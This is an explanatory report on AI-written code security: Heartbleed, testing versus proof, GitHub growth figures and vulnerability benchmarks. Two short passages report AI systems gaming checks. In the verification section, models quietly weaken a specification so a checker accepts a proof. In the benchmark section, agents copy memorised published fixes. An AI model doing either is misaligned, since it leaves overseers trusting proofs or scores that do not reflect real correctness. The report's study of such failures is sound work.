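# AI-written code and whether formal verification can keep up with it

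## What does it mean to call AI-written code a moving target for verification?

AI-written code is source code produced mainly by a language model, whether or not a person reviewed it afterwards. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement for every input the requirement covers. Code is a moving target for verification because other people, and now AI systems, keep extending and editing it while verifiers work on the proofs. If the code grows faster than the proofs, and the new code contains flaws that attackers can exploit, the exposed part of the world's software grows even as verifiers get better at their work.

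AI-written code is a moving target because it changes as well as grows, and a proof applies only to one exact version of a program. *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (Wheeler, 2014) notes that human security reviews have a similar limit, since they cover a single version of software that then goes on changing. The limit is stricter for proofs because an edit can leave a program correct and still invalidate its old proof. In a set of slides, the developers of Lean, a programming language also used to write and check proofs, report that an earlier automatic prover called Z3 caught thousands of defects at Microsoft, but that when people used it to verify whole programs, minor code edits broke the proofs. The slides also give a more hopeful example, in which Microsoft engineers keep rewriting parts of the cryptographic library SymCrypt to suit new hardware and the verifiers adapt the proofs.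 The amount of work an edit creates evidently depends on the tools.

### One missing check

Heartbleed is a useful example for learning the vocabulary of software security. It was a mistake in OpenSSL, a widely used library that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites. Two computers on an encrypted connection can exchange "heartbeat" messages to confirm that the other end is still there. *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012) sets the format: one byte for the type of message, two bytes stating the length of the payload, the payload itself, and at least 16 bytes of random padding. The receiver must send back an exact copy of the payload. If the stated length is too large, the receiver must silently discard the message.

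OpenSSL's programmers left out that last rule. Their code read the stated length, set aside memory for a reply of that size, and copied that many bytes from the place where the payload began. Suppose an attacker sends a 20-byte message with a single byte of real payload, and writes 65,535 in the length field, the largest number that fits in two bytes. The code copies the payload byte, the 16 bytes of padding, and then 65,518 bytes of whatever happens to lie next in memory, and sends all of it to the attacker. NIST's *CVE-2014-0160 Detail*, the record of the flaw at the US standards agency, mentions private keys among the things that attackers could read this way. The repair took a few lines. The one that matters most appears in BoringSSL's *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*, from Google's fork of OpenSSL:

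```c
if (1 + 2 + payload + 16 > s->s3->rrec.length)
    return 0;
```

Here `payload` is the length the sender stated, and `rrec.length` is the number of bytes that arrived. For the attacker's message, the left side is 65,554 and the right side is 20, so the function stops and sends nothing.

Heartbleed was a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do what its owner does not want. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a catalogue of individual published vulnerabilities, where Heartbleed is CVE-2014-0160. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a catalogue of kinds of mistake. MITRE's *CWE-125*, the entry for reading outside a buffer (a block of memory set aside for some data), gives Heartbleed as an example, in which an inconsistent length field (CWE-130) led to a read past the buffer's end (CWE-126). The difference between the catalogues matters when counting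 flaws, because a researcher can find CWEs in code that a model wrote a minute ago, whereas OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a flaw receives a CVE number only once it is public knowledge and belongs to a specific product.

How much a flaw matters also depends on who can reach it. NIST defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The heartbeat code was on the attack surface because anyone who could open a connection could send a heartbeat. In its advisory of 7 April, OpenSSL (2014) told users to upgrade to a repaired version or, if they could not do so at once, to rebuild the library with heartbeats switched off. Rebuilding left the flawed lines in the source files but took them off the attack surface.

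### What testing, static analysis and proof can establish

A reviewer had approved the faulty code, and people routinely ran tools on OpenSSL that look for this kind of mistake, but the flaw stayed in released versions for about two years.

Testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what should happen. A passing test shows only that the program works for that input. Wheeler calculates that trying every possible input to a program that adds two 64-bit numbers would keep a processor busy for 13.5 sextillion years, so testers have to choose, and they mostly pick inputs that ordinary users would send. Such tests would not have exposed Heartbleed, because heartbeat requests that stated their true length worked correctly. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercised would not have helped either, because the fault was a missing check and coverage tools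 can only report on lines that exist.

Fuzzing, which runs a program on many semi-random inputs and watches for crashes, failed for a different reason, which is that reading past the end of a buffer seldom causes a crash. Fuzzing can find this kind of flaw with better tools. Wheeler reports that in 2015 Hanno Boeck found Heartbleed in six hours by combining a fuzzer with AddressSanitizer, a tool that halts a program when it touches memory it should not. Engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon, who discovered the flaw independently of Google, had used a fuzzer that checked the replies for leaked data. Even so, testing of this sort cannot prove that no flaws remain.

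A static analyser looks for likely flaws in code without running it. Lippert (2014), writing in *Heartbleed and static analysis* from the company behind the analyser Coverity, explains that such tools look for paths from "sources", where outside data enters a program, to "sinks", the operations that such data should not reach unchecked. Heartbleed seems to fit this pattern, since a number from the network was used as the size of a memory copy. Coverity missed it, and the company shipped a checker for such defects only after the disclosure. Regehr, who had gone through Coverity's findings on OpenSSL with a programming class, guessed that the tool lost track of the data behind two layers of pointers. Regehr then simplified OpenSSL's memory handling and ran the tool again. It reported 173 new defects, but not Heartbleed. Analysers like this one use rules of thumb to process huge amounts of existing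 code with little human help, so a clean report does not guarantee that the code is free of flaws.

Other static analysers make the opposite trade-off. Regehr's example is Frama-C, which raises an alarm until it can prove that a given class of defect is absent. On the heartbeat code, it would calculate that the stated length can be anything from 0 to 65,535, compare that range with the buffer size, and raise an alarm that only a real fix would remove. Such tools also raise alarms about harmless code and need far more guidance from the user.

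At that point static analysis starts to become formal verification. A proof covers all inputs at once because it treats them as unknowns, as algebra does. In the repaired heartbeat code, execution gets past the new check only if 1 + 2 + payload + 16 is at most the length of the message, so payload is at most length − 19. The copy starts 3 bytes into the message, so it ends no later than byte length − 16, still within bounds. This argument holds for every possible message. No such argument exists for the original code, and anyone attempting the proof would have got stuck at the flaw. Wheeler thinks that trying to prove almost anything about the function would have exposed it, since C doesn't define what an out-of-bounds read does and most verification systems allow no conclusions about a program that might perform one.

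### Why the author of a proof does not matter

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, a precise statement in a formal language of what the program must or must not do. The rule about discarding oversized heartbeats is a specification only in the everyday sense, and a programmer can forget to follow it. Frama-C comes with a formal specification for `memcpy`, the C function that copies memory. One of its lines reads `requires \valid_read(((char*)src)+(0..n - 1))`, which means that all *n* bytes at the source must be readable. A heartbeat function that answered every request with zeros could satisfy this line and still break the standard, which requires an exact copy of the payload.

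A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so users don't need to trust whoever wrote the proof. Similarly, finding the factors of 4,294,967,297 by hand is hard, but anyone given 641 and 6,700,417 can multiply them in a minute to confirm the answer, even if it came from a fraud or a guess. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a researcher who works on a verified compiler, applies this idea to language models. A model can write both the program and the proof by any means, and the checker rejects the proof if it is wrong.

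This is a large part of the appeal of formal verification for AI-written code, but the same essay points out a gap. Models sometimes silently weaken the statement they have to prove to make the proof easier. The checker then accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement, so a person still has to read the specification, even if they ignore the proof.

A proof guarantees how a program will behave only if the trusted base is also correct. This base usually includes the checker, the compiler that turns source code into machine instructions, the runtime and the hardware. Lean's designers keep the core of their checker small for this reason, and other programmers have written independent versions of it, so that a disagreement between two versions reveals a bug in at least one. The trusted base varies by project. SampCert, a verified Lean library that adds random noise to protect private data, is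 delivered to users through a custom translator instead of Lean's compiler, so its trusted base includes the translator but not that compiler.

### More code, worse code and a growing backlog

The statement that AI-written code is outrunning verification can mean that there is more code, that each line is less safe, or that defenders are falling further behind. People often run these together, and some simple bookkeeping keeps them apart. Let *L* be the number of lines that programmers and models add in a month, and *d* the vulnerability density of those lines, here the number of vulnerabilities per line. Let *r* be the number of vulnerabilities that defenders remove in the same month by any method. The total stock of vulnerabilities *V* then changes by

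Δ*V* = *L* × *d* − *r*

More code means a rising *L*, less safe code means a rising *d*, and defenders fall further behind when *V* rises. Any of these can happen alone:

- *L* can double while *d* stays put and defenders raise *r* to match, in which case there is more code, no less safe than before, and no growth in the backlog.
- *d* can rise while *L* stays flat, if AI tools replace hand-written code line for line with something worse, and better repair tools can still lift *r* enough to cover the difference.
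- *V* can rise while *L* and *d* both stay constant, because whenever *r* is below *L* × *d* the leftover flaws pile up month after month.

The formula is crude. It counts Heartbleed the same as a flaw in a program that no attacker can reach. It also has no term for attackers, whose tools may improve and make an unchanged *V* more dangerous. But it is good enough to sort the evidence. Counts of new code help estimate *L*, and security tests of generated code help estimate *d*, but nobody can tell whether the backlog is growing without some estimate of *r*.

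### Proofs afterwards or proofs from the start

Developers can use proofs in two broad ways, which affect different terms of the formula. Retrofitting means adding proofs to code that was written without them. It affects *r* somewhat indirectly, because the proof attempt fails at the flaw and somebody then repairs the code. OpenSSL contains an example of retrofitting. Wheeler notes that its implementation of SHA-256, a function that computes a short fingerprint of any piece of data, has a complete machine-checked proof, but this did not protect the heartbeat code elsewhere in the library. Retrofitters also have to work with the code as it was written, and Regehr would not have planned on getting OpenSSL through Frama-C "in a week or three".

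The alternative is to have an AI system write the proof together with the program, which lowers *d* for new code. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* sketches a version in which a model writes software in a language built for proofs, such as Lean, along with a proof of correctness. A checker then examines the proof, and a compiler that has itself been proved correct produces the executable.

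A similar but weaker approach is to generate code in a memory-safe language, such as Rust outside its "unsafe" blocks, whose rules prevent errors like Heartbleed's over-read without anyone writing a proof. Wheeler says choosing a safer language for a new program takes almost no extra effort, but calls switching an existing one like OpenSSL a big effort. Proofs are probably also easier to write for new programs, but that doesn't help with code that is already running. New code is also still a moving target. When a coding agent, an AI system that edits and tests software with little human input, changes a verified function, it has to supply a proof for the new version too, or the function becomes unverified again.

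## How fast is the volume of AI-written code growing?

The most detailed counts of new code come from GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing and sharing software, which has more than 225 million developer accounts. A repository holds a project's files and their history. A commit is a recorded change to a repository, a push uploads one or more commits, and a pull request proposes merging a set of changes into a project. GitHub counts all of these, but none of them measures lines of code, the *L* in the formula for the stock of vulnerabilities.

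GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the company's annual report, came out on 28 October and covers the twelve months to 30 September. Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom* (2026) lists its totals for three years:

| Activity on GitHub | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 ÷ 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes | 5.2 billion | 6.7 billion | 17.9 billion | 2.7 |
| Commits | 10.0 billion | 12.9 billion | 34.3 billion | 2.7 |
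| Merged pull requests | 402 million | 538 million | 1.3 billion | 2.4 |

The commit totals include public and private repositories, according to Xataka's *GitHub ha tenido que hacer algo a gran escala* (2026). The Japanese technology site @IT (2026) adds that GitHub excluded spam, its own staff and any bots it could identify. By these totals, commits grew about 2.7-fold in a year, after growing 29% the year before.

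The yearly totals understate the current pace because most of the growth is recent. In a post about its outages, GitHub (2026) says growth accelerated in the second half of December 2025, and @IT describes a further jump around June. Kumari (2026), in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*, reports 7.38 billion commits for September 2026, more than five times as many as in September 2025. Pushes rose 4.9-fold over the same period, and merged pull requests rose nearly fourfold.

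Coding agents account for much of this. In March 2026, 17% of pull requests began as an agent's draft. By September the share was over 40%, or 110 million pull requests that month, which @IT puts at about six times the March number. This fits an earlier count in DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka tsunamisi GitHub’ı vurdu* (2026), a Turkish report based on The Information, of 4 million AI pull requests in September 2025 and over 17 million in March. If the counts are comparable, agents opened roughly 27 times as many pull requests in September 2026 as a year earlier. By the same figures, pull requests with no detected agent also grew between March and September, from roughly 90 million a month to as many as 165 million. Some of those probably came from agents too, since GitHub counted only drafts it could recognise as an agent's.

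Growth in public repositories looks slower. Contributions to them, which include comments and reviews as well as pushes, rose from 1.12 billion to 2.5 billion in a year. Help Net Security's *Open-source collaboration is growing worldwide and putting pressure on maintainers* (2026) reports that a narrower measure, the pushes and pull requests developers send to public repositories in other economies, rose by 16% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. That was the second-fastest quarterly growth since 2020, but it is equivalent to only about 80% a year and came before the jump in June.

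### The 14-fold claim

A much larger growth figure circulated in the spring. On 4 April the programmer Willison (2026) quoted Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, as saying there were 1 billion commits in 2025 and now 275 million a week, on pace for 14 billion in 2026. Latent Space's *GitHub's plan for Agents* (2026), a podcast interview with Daigle, restated this as "14x" growth, and DonanımHaber put the number in its headline.

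The comparison mixes two different counts. The 1 billion comes from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025), which reports 986 million commits in its text. But the table beside that text gives a monthly average of 82.19 million "code pushes", or 986 million a year. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* also uses both "commits" and "pushes" for the same number. A push can contain several commits, so the two aren't interchangeable.

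The older number, 986 million, also seems to leave out private repositories. The method notes in Octoverse 2025 say that its figures cover only public activity unless otherwise stated. Octoverse 2026 counts 6.7 billion pushes for 2025, and 986 million is 15% of that, close to the 18.5% of all contributions that Octoverse 2025 attributed to public repositories. The "1 billion commits" were therefore almost certainly pushes to public repositories.

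Daigle's 275 million a week, however, looks like a count of all commits. It comes to about 1.2 billion a month, close to the monthly peak of 1.4 billion that GitHub reported that April. It should therefore be compared with the 12.9 billion commits of 2025. At 275 million a week, a year's total would have been 14.3 billion, a rise of about 11%. Daigle's remark in the podcast that GitHub was handling more commits in a month than in all of the previous year seems to come from the same mix-up, since even September's 7.38 billion is well below 12.9 billion.

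As Daigle predicted, growth did not stay linear, and the total for the year to September was far above the April projection. The valid comparison is 34.3 billion against 12.9 billion, or 2.7-fold growth. Merged pull requests can be used to check this, because their figures barely changed between the two editions. Octoverse 2025 gave 402.7 million for 2024 and 518.7 million for 2025, while Octoverse 2026 gave 402 million and 538 million. Merges then grew about 2.4-fold or 2.5-fold, depending on which 2025 figure is used.

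### Monthly figures that don't add up

The monthly commit figures also require care. GitHub reported 1.4 billion commits for April. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) gives 2.9 billion for August. The September figure is 7.38 billion. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026) presents these as points on one exponential curve, which would mean that commits grew 2.5-fold between August and September.

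The annual total makes that very unlikely. The monthly figures allow at most 1.4 billion, April's peak, for each month from October to April, and 2.9 billion for each month from May to August. With September's 7.38 billion, that adds up to 28.8 billion for the year, 5.5 billion short of the reported 34.3 billion. The 2.9 billion may have been an early reading for an unfinished August, but raising August to September's level still leaves the total about 1 billion short.

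GitHub doesn't say in its outage posts what the charts count, so the reason for the gap is unclear. The charts may leave out some repositories or some kinds of commit. The April and August figures are comparable, since GitHub puts them side by side, and they show commits doubling in four months. September's figure is best compared with the one for September 2025, as GitHub does when it reports the fivefold rise.

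### What share of new code do models write?

Commit counts don't show how much of each change came from a model, but several companies have published the share of their code that AI generates. At Google, AI generated 25% of new code in 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Google's engineers approve this code before the company accepts it.

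Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports higher shares. In the second quarter of 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code entering the company's production codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to company data described in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026). The "over 90%" in the headline is an estimate by Anthropic's leadership that also counts scripts and experimental code. By September, Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to the codebase, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), an AI-generated Chinese news item about Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing.

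Other companies' numbers are hard to compare with these. Thubron (2026), in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by*, lists shares from about 35% at the streaming service Fubo to 84% at the financial company Chime, and warns that some refer to new code and others to shipped or AI-assisted code. Microsoft's 20% to 30% describes code inside its repositories. That kind of share is normally much lower than a share of new code, because repositories include years of older work.

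Surveys cover more than a handful of technology companies, but they rely on respondents' estimates. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) describes one by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools. The 979 respondents to the relevant question estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, and they expected 55% for 2026. Everyone surveyed had used AI at work in the preceding year, so the average for all programmers was probably lower. In a survey for the software company New Relic, 67% of 200 US technology managers put AI's share of their organisation's weekly code between 51% and 75%, but the sample came from larger companies that already used AI for software engineering. EconoTimes concludes that averaging such numbers would not give a share for the whole industry.

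Even the exact share of code written by AI would not be enough to calculate how much the total had grown. If people kept writing as much code as before and models wrote the rest, a 50% AI share would mean that total output had doubled, and a 75% share that it had quadrupled. But the share could also reach 75% with no growth if models only wrote code that people would otherwise have written.

Anthropic is unusual in publishing volume as well. Its engineers each shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. For the third quarter, the filing gives more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to 金融界. The jump from eight to 45 in one quarter is so steep that the two figures may not measure the same thing. Anthropic called the eightfold figure almost certainly an overstatement of the real gain in productivity, and the median estimate among 130 employees surveyed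 in March was a fourfold gain. The volume of code still matters for security, because code that adds nothing to productivity can contain a vulnerability just as easily as useful code.

### From commits to software that people use

Commits, lines, merged changes and deployed software can all grow at different rates. A commit may change a single character or thousands of lines. Xataka points out that an agent working on one task may push a change, run the tests and push again several times, so commits can multiply while the finished code grows much less. Code can also grow faster than commits. Daigle told Latent Space that GitHub's engineers used to assume a push was generally a certain size, and that this is no longer true.

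GitHub's annual totals show little sign that agents are mainly splitting the same work into smaller commits, though this is a rough test. GitHub recorded about 24 commits for every merged pull request in 2025 and about 26 in 2026. By September, however, the ratio was rising, as commits had grown more than fivefold in a year and merges less than fourfold. GitHub's headline totals don't include a count of lines. Some new lines replace old ones, which leaves the program no bigger but can still introduce flaws.

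Merging is a better sign that somebody wanted the code. @IT reports that developers merged 90% of agent-started pull requests within two weeks in September, up from 83% in February. The September rate for other pull requests was about 86%. But a merge only shows that a change entered a project. In a repository with a single owner, that person may be the only one who ever looks at the change, and the finished program may have no users.

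This matters because new repositories have produced about 55% of all commits since June. If that share held in September, they accounted for roughly 4.1 billion of the month's 7.38 billion commits. If their share a year earlier was anywhere from zero to 55%, they would account for between 55% and 69% of the increase in commits since then.

Perhaps nobody but their creators will ever use many of these projects. GitHub users were creating about 24 million repositories a month by August 2026, up from an average of about 10 million a month in the year to August 2025. Daigle described a new group of people who build a side app over a weekend for friends or to try out an idea. New repositories that contain instructions for AI agents receive eight times as many commits, on average, as those without. Xataka cautions that this doesn't show an eightfold gain in productivity, and that people may use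 AI in the other repositories too.

Throwaway projects can't explain all of the growth. If the 55% share for new repositories held in September, the other 45% of that month's commits, about 3.3 billion, went to older ones. All of GitHub, including new repositories, recorded less than 1.5 billion commits in September 2025, so activity in older repositories must have more than doubled in a year. Some earlier evidence also indicates that agents work on serious projects. GitHub compared public repositories that had received pull requests from its Copilot coding agent with a random sample that had not. Those with the agent's pull requests tended to be older and larger and to have more stars, which users award to projects they like. The comparison covers May to September 2025, before the boom, so it may not describe the people who have joined since.

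Nobody has published a comparable total for deployed code, meaning code that runs on a server or device somebody relies on. GitHub can see that a change was merged but often not whether anyone installed the result. Its Actions service, which runs automated jobs, ran 3.26 billion times in September, more than four times as often as a year earlier, but many of those jobs were tests, and some had nothing to do with releasing software. Outsiders can see even less, because 81.5% of contributions in 2025 went to private repositories. Anthropic's production figures come closest to a direct measurement, but they cover only one company, which builds coding agents and has a strong reason to use them heavily.

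It is therefore safe to say that deployed code is growing and that models write a rising share of it, at least at large technology companies. It is unknown whether it is growing by 50% a year or fivefold. The growth rate also matters less for some code, since a million abandoned weekend apps would add a lot to GitHub's totals but almost nothing to the attack surface.

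## How often do AI models write vulnerable code in controlled tests, and do people do better?

How this new code affects security depends partly on its vulnerability density, *d* in the formula for the stock of vulnerabilities. Much of the evidence on *d* comes from controlled tests, in which models write code for a fixed set of tasks and researchers check it for flaws.

In an early test, *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave GitHub Copilot, then a new code-completion tool, 89 scenarios built around known weaknesses. About 40% of the resulting programs were vulnerable. A partial rerun in 2023 gave about 27%, according to *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026). Two 2023 studies of people using such assistants came to different conclusions. Perry and colleagues (2023)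 found that participants with an assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more confident in their code. *Lost at C* (Sandoval and colleagues, 2023) found only a small effect, with assisted programmers producing critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the control group. Since then, testers have compared more than 100 models on identical tasks, and some testers now attack running programs instead of scanning short snippets.

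### Veracode's 80 tasks

Veracode, a company that sells security testing, has repeated the same test since 2025 and describes the method in its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026). In each task, the model has to write a function from a comment that describes it. Veracode chose functions that a programmer can write either securely or insecurely, and its prompts don't mention security. The test has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weaknesses. Veracode's own static analyser checks the code for known vulnerabilities.

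Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives these pass rates:

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure cryptography | The program uses an algorithm that attackers can break | 87% |
| SQL injection | A user's input becomes part of a database command | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | A user's input runs as a script in someone else's browser | 15% |
| Log injection | A user's input adds false entries to the program's log | 12% |

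Models passed 56% of the security tasks on average, against 55% in the first report in 2025. Almost all the code was syntactically correct, so models have become much better at writing code that compiles but not much better at these security tasks. *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) reports that models passed 63% of the Python tasks but only 30% of the Java tasks, even though Java had improved more clearly than any other language.

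OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 68%, the highest of the 11 new models in the 2026 report, and six of the others scored between 50% and 53%. In its spring update, Veracode gave OpenAI's GPT-5 models higher scores, 70% to 72%, when they used extended reasoning, which means working through a problem step by step before answering.

Veracode's breakdowns don't match its overall pass rate of 56%. The pass rates in the table average 49% if each weakness has the same number of tasks. Coding models averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%, so no mix of the two could average 56%. The overall rate may cover a different set of models from the breakdowns. By any of these figures, models failed roughly half the tasks.

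Veracode built every task around a choice between a secure and an insecure solution, so its 44% figure isn't the share of all AI-written code that is vulnerable. Most functions in a real program don't involve a database command, a web page, a log entry or a cipher. As an illustration, if one function in 20 involved such a choice and models chose wrongly 44% of the time, about 2% of functions would contain one of these flaws.

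The average also depends on the mix of tasks. The same models would have passed 85% of tasks if the test had included only cryptography and SQL, and about 14% if it had included only the other two kinds. The test is therefore better for comparing models, or tracking one weakness over time, than for estimating *d*.

Code that fails a task may not be exploitable. A function that puts text into a web page is dangerous if the text comes straight from a visitor, but harmless if another part of the program has already cleaned it, and it's often impossible to tell which is true from the function alone. Code that passes can still contain weaknesses other than the four Veracode chose.

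### Confirming flaws with a solver

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, tried to avoid false alarms by having a solver confirm the flaws. Seven models each answered 500 prompts, 100 in each of five security-critical areas, producing 3,500 pieces of code. COBALT, an analysis tool from the researchers' own company, searched the code for suspicious patterns. Where it could, it turned each pattern into a formula and passed it to Z3, the automatic prover that Microsoft used to verify programs. Here Z3 instead searched for an input that would make the program fail.

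The typical flaw was a single line of C that reserves memory for *n* whole numbers:

```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

Each number takes 4 bytes, so the program needs 4*n* bytes. In 32-bit arithmetic, results wrap around to zero at 2³². If *n* is 2³⁰ + 1, then 4*n* is 2³² + 4, which wraps around to 4. The program reserves 4 bytes, enough for one number, and may then write more than a billion numbers into that space. Z3 finds such an *n* by searching for one where the wrapped value of 4*n* is smaller than *n*.

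COBALT flagged 55.8% of the code. The rate ranged from 48.4% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also varied by type of prompt, from 25% for cryptography to 87% for integer arithmetic. Z3 confirmed 1,055 findings, equivalent to about 30% of the samples. The rest were pattern matches, like those of an ordinary static analyser.

Even the confirmed findings are weaker than the researchers' phrase "formally proven exploitable" suggests. Z3 showed that the arithmetic can go wrong for some *n*, but not that an attacker can supply that *n*, since the code that calls the function may limit it. The example also assumes 32-bit sizes. On a 64-bit system the same multiplication gives the correct answer, because 2³² + 4 fits in 64 bits. Blain and Noiseux tested only seven selected findings by running the code. Six led to a crash or a successful attack, and a check built into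 Python blocked the seventh.

Blain and Noiseux also ran six other analysis tools on a smaller set of 90 confirmed flaws, and these tools missed 88. They conclude that ordinary tools can't detect this kind of overflow. This may be right, but they relied only on COBALT and Z3 to identify flaws, so the other tools would also have scored badly if much of the flagged code were harmless in practice. The sample is also limited because every prompt concerned security-critical code, as in Veracode's test, and the researchers left out the companies' most capable models.

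### Tests that attack the finished program

BaxBench avoids most arguments about false alarms by running real attacks. Each task is to build the backend of a web application, the part that runs on a server. *MACGen* (2026) reports that BaxBench has 392 tasks, which combine 28 kinds of application with 14 software frameworks in six languages. The tester starts the finished application, sends it ordinary requests to see whether it works, and then tries a set of exploits. An application counts as secure only if it works and every exploit fails.

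*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) contains recent results for single frameworks, with 28 tasks in each run. Without security advice, a model that wrote each application in one go produced 26 that worked, and 17 of those (65%) withstood the exploits. In two runs with a coding agent, 16 of 23 and 18 of 24 working applications did. Attackers could therefore have broken into roughly a quarter to a third of the working applications. The samples are small, so the true rate behind the 65% could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 81%.

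Older or smaller models can score much lower on BaxBench, but not always because their code is less secure. *SecPI* (2026) reports very low scores for reasoning models that otherwise program well, and suggests that BaxBench's unusual format may be the cause.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) describes SusVibes, which tests coding agents on changes to existing software. Its tasks come from the histories of real projects, and each is a feature that a human developer first wrote with a vulnerability that was later fixed. The agent receives a description of the feature that doesn't mention the flaw, and hidden tests check whether the agent's version has the same flaw.

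One task comes from Home Assistant, a home automation program that used to serve its error log without checking for a login, so anyone on the network could read it. Compagna (2026) describes in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 read the surrounding code, found that the usual way of serving a file skipped the login check, and wrote a version that required a login. No other model that Compagna's company had tested got this task right.

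That company, Endor Labs, also sells security products. It runs agents on 200 of these tasks and tells them to follow good security practice. The table combines its June scores with those reported in September in Compagna's *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026) and the Fable 5.1 post. The last column is the number of secure solutions divided by the number of working ones.

| Model and agent software | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working solutions |
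|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 36.9% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5, Cursor | 72.6% | 29% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 60.3% | 19.6% | 33% |

Even the best agents left the old flaw in more than half of their working solutions. But results on this test have improved much more than Veracode's averages. In April, Claude Opus 4.7 set a record even though about four in five of its solutions were still vulnerable, according to Haynes (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.7 Sets New Records*. One possible reason for the difference is that agents can read the rest of the project, as Fable 5.1 did with Home Assistant, whereas Veracode's models complete one function from a comment. The software around the model matters too. Compagna (2026),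 in *Claude Fable 5, take two*, attributes Fable 5's higher score under Cursor to the change of agent software alone.

Some of these models had also memorised the answers. Endor Labs gives no credit when it concludes that an agent copied or remembered the published fix. Without this rule, Opus 5 would have scored 46.4% for security and Fable 5.1 41.3%, reversing their order.

SusVibes can't show whether people do better, because it includes only features that human developers got wrong at first. Their original versions would all fail the hidden tests, so a score of 37% doesn't show that agents are safer than people. The hidden tests also check only for the original flaw. *SecureVibeBench* (2025), a similar benchmark built from 41 C and C++ projects, adds a static analyser to catch new flaws that the agent introduces.

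### The same functions, written by people and by models

A fair comparison needs people and models to write the same code, preferably code that nobody chose for its security risks. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, come closest. They collected 787,562 functions that people had written in Python, Java and C for more than 34,000 public projects. They had three models each write every function from its description and opening line, then scanned the human and model versions with Semgrep, a static analyser that matches patterns in code.

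In the table, the shares come from the researchers, while the densities divide their total number of findings by the approximate number of lines.

| Language | Flagged functions, people | Flagged functions, models | Findings per 1,000 lines, people | Findings per 1,000 lines, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 5.7–8.0% | 7 | 17–25 |
| Java | 3.0% | 6.1–19.6% | 4 | 14–45 |
| C | 8.9% | 6.7–9.4% | 8 | 11–25 |

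In Python and Java, people did better than every model tested. Much of the difference in Python came from command injection, where a user's input becomes part of an instruction to the operating system. Semgrep found 2,243 cases in the human code and 13,419 in GPT-3.5's code.

In C, by contrast, people and models had similar shares of flagged functions. Semgrep reported 13,565 serious findings in the human-written code, compared with 5,941 to 11,491 for the models. Most of these were buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory.

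The models' advantage in C largely disappears after adjusting for length. Their functions were on average less than half as long as the human ones, and Improta and colleagues think the models often left out error handling and unusual cases. Per 1,000 lines of C, people had about 1.8 serious findings, while the models had 1.5, 1.9 and 5.8. Findings per function are the better measure of how risky it is to give a model a particular job, while findings per line correspond to *d*. The models had more findings per line in all three languages.

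The overall shares are also far below Veracode's 44%, as expected for ordinary functions, although the two tests used different analysers and models.

The comparison has serious limits. GPT-3.5 wrote the Python and Java versions, and the other models were small or dated by 2026. Semgrep can raise false alarms, and nobody checked whether the generated functions worked. The models saw only a short description and one line of code, while the human authors knew their whole project and may have revised the function many times. The models may also have seen the human versions during training and copied from them, which would bias the comparison in the other direction.

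Improta and colleagues also tried a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 of the functions. Its versions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java and about four-fifths as long in C, so missing code explains less of the result. Semgrep flagged 30.2% of Claude's functions and 22.7% of the human ones. The gap was clear in Python (28.0% against 15.5%), borderline in C (46.5% against 40.0%) and too small to be statistically significant in Java (16.0% against 12.5%). Serious findings were more common in Claude's code than in human code in Python, and almost equally common in C and Java.

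This gap probably overstates the difference on ordinary code. The researchers chose 600 functions on which at least two of the older models had made the same kind of mistake, and Claude often repeated it. The human versions didn't have to contain any flaws, so the selection favoured people. SusVibes has the opposite bias because it includes only tasks that people first got wrong. The best current estimate is that a strong model writes somewhat less secure Python than experienced open-source developers, and that any difference in Java and C is small.

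### Reasoning, instructions and extra training

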